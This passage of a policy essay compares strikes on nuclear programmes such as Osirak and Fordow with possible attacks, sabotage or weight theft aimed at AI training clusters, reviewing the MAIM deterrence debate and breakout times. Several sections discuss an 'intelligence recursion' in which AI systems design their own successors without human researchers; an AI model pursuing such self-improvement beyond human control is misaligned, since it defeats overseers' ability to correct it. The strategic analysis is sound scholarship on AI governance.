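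An attack on Stargate UAE, the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, would be harder to classify. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video that named it as a potential target and showed its location, which had not been public, on a map. The 1-gigawatt AI cluster was still unfinished, like Osirak in 1981. But it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted during the war. Iran could bomb the cluster to punish the UAE for hosting those troops, whatever it thought of the models that companies might run there.

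### What is left after a strike

At two bytes each, a trained model's trillion weights fill 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A company can keep identical copies in several countries, and destroying one does no harm to the others. Iran could move its enriched uranium before the bombing but couldn't duplicate it, so anyone who seized the missing stock would leave Iran with less. Each extra copy of the weights also gives spies another chance to steal them.

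Copies of data help only if the owner makes them early enough and keeps them far enough away, as the experience of AWS customers in Bahrain shows. Most of them moved their work after the first zone was damaged in March and before the second one failed. By September AWS had given up on restoring data that existed only in that region. A company that kept every copy of its weights at one cluster, or at several clusters close together, could lose them all.

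Even an unfinished model can survive the destruction of the cluster training it, because engineers save the weights at intervals. A company that stores these copies elsewhere loses only the training done since the last copy and can resume when it finds another cluster. Iraq had no similar backup when Israel destroyed Osirak, though its scientists and fuel survived. AI researchers and their methods would probably survive a strike too, since few researchers need to work in the same building as the chips.

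The chips would be much harder to replace. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 will have cost $58 billion when it is complete. Justin Copie, the head of an Amazon partner company, told Haranas that computing capacity is already scarce. How quickly an owner could rebuild would depend on its suppliers. The UAE gets its Nvidia chips under an agreement with the United States, which could refuse to replace them, as France refused to rebuild Osirak. China may be better placed to rebuild because Huawei uses its own Ascend chips at Horinger.

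A small remnant of a cluster is also less useful for training than a small remnant of a uranium programme is for making a bomb. Iran could finish enriching enough uranium for a weapon within weeks with less than 1 percent of the number of centrifuges it is thought to have lost. A training run that takes three months on a whole cluster would take 25 years on 1 percent of it.

That comparison applies only to training. A company needs far fewer chips to run one copy of a finished model than to train it, and it can run copies in many data centres at once. Destroying the original cluster after training therefore does not destroy the model. American planners faced a similar problem in 1994 with North Korea's plutonium.

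The risk of fallout set a deadline for Begin's attack on Osirak, but it does not set one for an attack on a cluster, because a data centre contains no fission products. The end of training is a less definite deadline, because partly trained versions of the model may already be useful and outsiders may not know when the run will finish.

Destroying chips after training could still matter, because the number of chips limits how many copies of the model can run at once. An owner that loses 90 percent of its chips can run about a tenth as many copies. A strike might therefore gain time for a rival that fears what millions of copies could do together, such as speeding up weapons research. It would come too late for a rival that fears what a single copy could do, such as helping to design a biological weapon.

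## How far can the nuclear record guide expectations for AI clusters?

A government that wants to stop a rival's AI project gains most by acting before the rival has a finished model to copy. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that governments would do this if they felt threatened enough. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang founded Scale AI. They expected that if one state came close to being the only one with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task, its rivals would sabotage the project.

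Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because either could still destroy the other after being struck first. They want states to leave their AI projects open to sabotage, roughly the opposite of what Iran did when it buried its nuclear plants so that nobody could destroy them.

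### What the proposal asks states to do

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument that a state with sole control of superintelligence might invent weapons so quickly that its rivals' nuclear forces no longer deterred it. Those rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use the AI peacefully, which is Fearon's commitment problem, so they would threaten to disable the project while they still could. They would start with covert sabotage and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers and design their own successors.

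The threat works only if rivals can find a project, judge what it is doing and damage it, so the proposal includes advice on where to build. It favours data centres in rural areas, where a rival could hit them without killing civilians, according to Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). It also asks the United States and China to watch each other's projects and distinguish dangerous ones from ordinary uses of AI, so that nobody attacks "datacenters that merely run consumer-facing AI services". Its suggested checks include AI-assisted inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways that a rival could take for "a drastic escalation".

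Hendrycks and Khoja, writing in September 2025, see MAIM as closer to attacks on nuclear programmes than to the nuclear deterrence its name suggests. MAD depends on retaliation, they write, whereas MAIM is "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". The American strikes, which had hit Fordow three months earlier, were preventive rather than pre-emptive.

Iran is a poor example of deterrence. Israel threatened Iran's nuclear plants for years, but Iran kept enriching uranium until the plants were bombed. The attacks then made the programme harder to monitor, because Iran stopped letting inspectors into the bombed plants. A state that attacked an AI project in the same way could lose the ability to monitor it, which MAIM depends on.

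### Would the threat stop anyone from building?

Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from the defence analyst Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. They argue that a state threatened with sabotage may as well pursue its AI project, because it would lose the project by giving in and lose much the same thing if the sabotage happened.

Suppose, for illustration, that a state values superintelligence at 100 and would have to spend 10 on the project, and that successful sabotage would wreck the project completely. The state gains on average by going ahead unless sabotage has more than a 90 percent chance of working. If successful sabotage also did 40 units of other harm, a chance of about 64 percent would be enough to deter the state. But a more harmful attack gives the victim more reason to retaliate.

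Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a state keeps racing. The threat might push the state towards less dangerous methods, and the state would have to divert resources from research to protection. If it hardened its project and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would continue in practice under that much pressure.

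The nuclear cases offer little evidence that the threat of attack keeps states from building. Iraq started again after Israel bombed Osirak, Syria built a reactor in secret, and Iran expanded its programme for two decades under threat. Governments that never began a programme because they feared an attack would leave little trace, so the threat may have deterred more states than we can see. But among states that did begin, fear of attack more often led them to build differently than to stop.

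### Red lines and warning time

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with the conditions that made MAD stable. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and knows whom to hit back. AI progress comes in small steps, so China might never find an obvious point at which to act against an American project. Sabotage might also fail, since a company could rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. Their most serious objection is that the owner could deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. In a 2018 nuclear policy review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative.

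Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these are the wrong standards. A saboteur under MAIM is not retaliating, so it has no attacker to identify, and fear of sabotage can deter even when nobody can prove who did it. They add that vague red lines can still work. No rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid, although Washington has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response.

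This addresses attribution and partly addresses red lines, though rivals may have spared the grid for other reasons. It doesn't settle how the owner of a wrecked cluster would respond. A similar worry about Pakistan's response helped keep India from bombing Kahuta.

Arnold objects in AI Frontiers that spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm might matter as much and leave no visible sign. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. A government could therefore miss a breakthrough, or mistake a stockpile of chips for a secret project and attack a harmless cloud service. American intelligence made both kinds of error about nuclear programmes. It overlooked most of Iraq's sites before the 1991 war and mistook empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri for a plutonium plant.

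Washington learned of the first Soviet atomic test when aircraft caught radioactive particles on paper filters, and even then some senior officials did not believe that the Soviets had a bomb. Rehman, who recounts this for the Modern War Institute, expects no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence. His comparison somewhat overstates how much harder AI is to detect, because the filters detected a bomb that already existed. Governments that attacked nuclear programmes early had to rely on less conclusive signs, such as a reactor under construction. A large AI cluster is at least as conspicuous as a reactor, but its purpose is much less clear.

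Even a correct warning may come too late. Barnett and Scher (2025) state in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that rivals must be able to detect and stop a dangerous project in less than the "breakout time", the time a state needs to advance secretly past the permitted level. Suppose spies need two months to notice a recursion, the government one month to decide and saboteurs two weeks to act. The threat then works only if the recursion takes longer than three and a half months.

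David Abecassis, another critic whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, thinks a recursion could take days or weeks. They reply that it takes months to years in most projections. No nuclear case can settle this, because it depends on how fast AI systems can improve one another. The timing matters more than almost anything else in the dispute, because a government can't sabotage a recursion that it discovers only after it is over.

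Barnett and Scher suggest that states could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres and chip factories. This may not be enough if existing AI systems can already automate AI research, and states might then have to delete those systems too. They say deletion looks difficult to verify. Verification was easier in Iran in one respect, because inspectors had a stock of uranium they could weigh.

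Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that better algorithms, better chips and training methods that work across many sites will eventually let developers surpass today's frontier models without a giant cluster. They conclude that deterrence could slow AI for a while but not stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja ask for little more than a delay, since they want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can replace it with something easier to verify.

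### When protection is half built

Fordow's construction put pressure on Israeli leaders to act quickly, though no nuclear case clearly shows that digging brought an attack forward. The same pressure could arise over an AI cluster if a rival could see the work, expected its weapons to fail once the cluster was buried, and had no other way to interfere. A cluster that draws a thousand megawatts would be slow to bury and easy to watch, so a rival would have plenty of warning. Even after the cluster was buried, the rival could attack its outside power and cooling, so it would have less reason to hurry than Israel believed it had at Fordow.

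MAIM might create a stricter deadline. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a reader defending the proposal suggested that a state could threaten to sabotage any attempt to build a large underground data centre. A government that made this threat publicly would have to act before the builders finished or admit that it was bluffing. Barnett and Scher raise a safer possibility, an international ban on putting data centres in bunkers or submarines. If a state broke the ban, the others would at least have agreed beforehand on how to interpret the construction.

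Expected improvements in computer security could also give a rival that relies on hackers reason to use them early. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that frontier projects may become so resistant to hacking and covert sabotage that only missiles could stop them. This is the same closing-window argument that applies to moving facilities under rock, but nuclear history offers little evidence on whether better computer security prompts early attacks.

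### Sabotage in place of bombs

The sabotage at Natanz was partly a substitute for an air raid. Saboteurs also targeted Osirak, an exposed reactor, damaging its parts in France before Israel bombed it. Governments seem to turn to sabotage whenever rock, distance or politics makes an air raid too difficult or risky, not only when a plant is too deep to bomb.

On that reading, the lesson of the nuclear record applies well to AI clusters. Bombing a cluster in the United States or China would be much easier than bombing Fordow but far more dangerous politically. Barnett and Scher's precedents include American cyber operations against the nuclear programme of North Korea, which Washington has been unwilling to bomb. Hendrycks and Khoja said in 2025 that security at most AI companies was "remarkably lax" and that powerful states could cut off the best AI hardware for months or years by interfering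 with its supply.

The effect of sabotage is less certain. Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising after Stuxnet. Barnett and Scher point out that each method may work only until the victim fixes the weakness, so a saboteur could eventually run out of methods. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that cyberattacks have rarely done severe, well-aimed damage even in wars between capable states, and that a large AI project could use its own models to find and fix bugs. A worried rival is likely to choose sabotage but cannot rely on it to stop the project.

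A state that wants to keep a rival from pulling far ahead might do better to steal the rival's model than to damage it, because a copy of the weights closes the gap. A.Q. Khan's theft of centrifuge designs helped Pakistan in a similar way, but his engineers still had to build the machines and enrich the uranium, whereas someone who steals a trained model needs only enough chips to run it.

### Counting what survived

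Estimates of how far the June 2025 strikes set back Iran's programme ranged from a few months to years because nobody could inspect the tunnels. Damage to an AI cluster above ground would be much easier to assess, because satellites could photograph the ruined halls and customers would notice the lost service.

But the attacker could not tell from photographs how much time it had gained, because that would depend on which copies of the model and which smaller data centres had survived. The nuclear parallel is more with Iran's missing uranium than with its centrifuges. If the attack was covert, even the physical damage could be hard to measure, as it was after Stuxnet.

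An attacker who does not know whether a strike worked could be tempted to strike again. This uncertainty could also discourage the first attack, if planners foresee it.

### Rebuilding in more places

States tend to disperse and hide a programme after it is attacked, as Iraq and Iran did, if they have the money, the skilled people and a continuing reason to want the result. The United States and China have all three. The UAE may already be following this pattern, since it reportedly plans to spread out its AI campus after Iran's drone strikes on data centres.

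Splitting a training run across sites can slow it down, but an owner under attack might accept that, much as Iraq accepted a slower route to bomb material.

Rapid growth would help the owner of AI clusters recover from an attack. Suppose a country's computing capacity doubles every year and an attacker destroys 90 percent of it. If the factories keep delivering chips as planned, the country has its old capacity back in about 11 months. Three years after the attack, it is only about two months behind its original schedule. These figures assume that investors keep paying and that the attacker does not return. Nuclear programmes rarely grew so fast, which is one reason losing a single reactor could matter so much to Iraq.

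An attack on an AI cluster would probably delay the owner far longer if the owner could not get replacement chips, as it would then be in Iraq's position after France refused to rebuild Osirak. This could happen if the owner depended on a foreign supplier that then refused to sell, or if the attacker also hit the chip factories, though that would mean a much wider war. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of the field, several researchers want to govern the supply of advanced chips much as states control fissile material.

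### Would fear of retaliation protect a cluster?

Fear of retaliation explains more of the nuclear record than burying facilities does, and it is the factor most likely to apply to the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the two countries' nuclear weapons as a reason to doubt that either would start a preventive war over AI. It adds that an attacker might be unable to eliminate the other side's programme, and that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They could quickly stop dismissing it if they came to believe that a rival was close to building it.

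*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier result with a mathematical model. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can use them, D is the damage from retaliation and I is a fixed cost. If D is 100, I is 1 and π is 50 percent, the prize must be worth more than 102. If π falls to 10 percent, it must be worth more than 910. A secure arsenal therefore makes a first strike very unattractive.

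In the model's race to AGI, nothing similar holds the players back. The winner dominates everyone else, so the losers cannot punish it, and a state that waits does not make a catastrophe less likely. But this result is about the decision to keep building. A government considering whether to bomb a cluster still has to consider retaliation, because its rival does not yet have AGI and still has all its missiles.

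An attacker's restraint depends on what it thinks it will lose by waiting. American officials might have been less willing to accept a Chinese bomb in 1964 if they had expected it to make their own nuclear forces useless. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that superintelligence could do this. Wildeford and Delaney are less sure, since states could probably protect enough of their nuclear weapons to strike back.

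The closest precedent may be missile defence, which also threatens to weaken a rival's deterrent. Barnett and Scher mention the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited such defences. The United States left the treaty in 2002 and built more of them, and Russia did not attack the sites. This is only mild evidence for restraint, because those defences could not have stopped a large Russian attack.

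### Which nuclear cases come closest?

Iraq, Syria and Iran are poor stand-ins for the leading AI states because none of them had nuclear weapons and each faced an attacker with a stronger air force. Israel could bomb Osirak and al-Kibar without risking its own destruction, but any state that bombed New Carlisle or a large Chinese cluster would run that risk.

The attacker would often be in a different position too. The states that bombed nuclear plants were ahead of their targets and wanted to stay ahead, whereas the state with the most reason to attack in an AI race would be the one falling behind. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which has a weak AI industry and might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' models. Russia's large nuclear arsenal would let it threaten far more than Iraq or Syria could, but its targets could destroy it in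 return.

China in 1963–64 and North Korea are closer matches. The United States had the means to attack both and held back, although it never feared their weapons as much as a government might fear superintelligence. The Soviet Union's decision not to strike China's nuclear plants in 1969 is closer still, because both sides already had the bomb. These three cases of restraint are encouraging but few, and it is less reassuring that the Soviet Union considered attacking another nuclear power at all.

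If these are the right comparisons, hardening would add little protection against an open attack on an American or Chinese cluster. In the earlier worked example, rock changed the decision only when the attacker stood to lose between 1.0 and 3.6 units by striking. The risk of nuclear war would put that loss far above this range, so a rival would leave even an exposed cluster alone. Rock could matter again if leaders thought they were about to lose everything, because the benefit of a strike would then also be enormous.

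The threat of retaliation is less clear when the attack is covert or the target belongs to a company. Rehman points out that Washington has not declared any AI companies off limits or said that its nuclear umbrella covers their computing infrastructure. He thinks an adversary might exploit this gap. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of AI assets as the most important priority in AI security. Some of the paper's authors work for firms that sell AI security services, though such a strategy is mainly a job for governments.

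### Clusters in smaller states

The safety of a cluster in a small allied country without nuclear weapons, such as the UAE, depends partly on whether an enemy expects the United States to fight for that country. The presence of a foreign supplier is not enough to deter an attack. Israel bombed Osirak even though French technicians worked there, but France had never promised to defend Iraq.

Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 show that an enemy will hit American-owned computing in a small state. They are weak evidence about peacetime, because Iran was already at war with the United States and had much less to lose by provoking it. An attacker in peacetime would have to guess whether Washington would respond to the loss of an American company's chips in Abu Dhabi as it would to an attack on Tennessee.

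Hardening could be worth more in such a country than in the United States. If the ally's promise is in doubt, the attacker's expected losses may be low enough that the strength of the building affects its decision to strike. Burial would also stop drones and ordinary bombs from reaching the chips. But the power lines and cooling equipment would remain exposed, and a small country has fewer places to spread out its clusters.

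### Expectations by owner and protection

In the table, "supported" means several cases show the same effect and the conditions for applying them to AI seem to hold. "Weakly supported" means the evidence comes from one case or from cases that differ in an important way. "Unsupported" means no case shows the effect or the cases show the opposite.

| Owner of the cluster | Protection | Expectation | Nuclear record |
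|---|---|---|---|
| United States or China | Exposed | Rivals avoid open attack in peacetime for fear of retaliation | Supported |
| United States or China | Exposed | Rivals that fear losing their nuclear deterrent still hold back | Weakly supported |
| United States or China | Exposed | Worried rivals turn to covert sabotage | Weakly supported |
| United States or China | Being hardened | Rivals bomb the site before the builders finish | Unsupported |
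| United States or China | Hardened | Burial deters an open attack that retaliation would not have deterred | Unsupported |
| United States or China | Dispersed | Destroying one site does not end the programme | Supported |
| Small state with a nuclear-armed ally | Exposed | An enemy attacks it during a war with the ally | Weakly supported |
| Small state with a nuclear-armed ally | Exposed | An enemy attacks it in peacetime to stop AI development | Unsupported |
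| Small state with a nuclear-armed ally | Hardened | An attacker needs heavier weapons or has to aim at power, cooling and entrances | Supported |
| State with no nuclear weapons and no such ally | Exposed | A stronger enemy that fears little retaliation may bomb it early | Supported |
| State with no nuclear weapons and no such ally | Hardened | A weaker attacker waits for help from a stronger one | Weakly supported |
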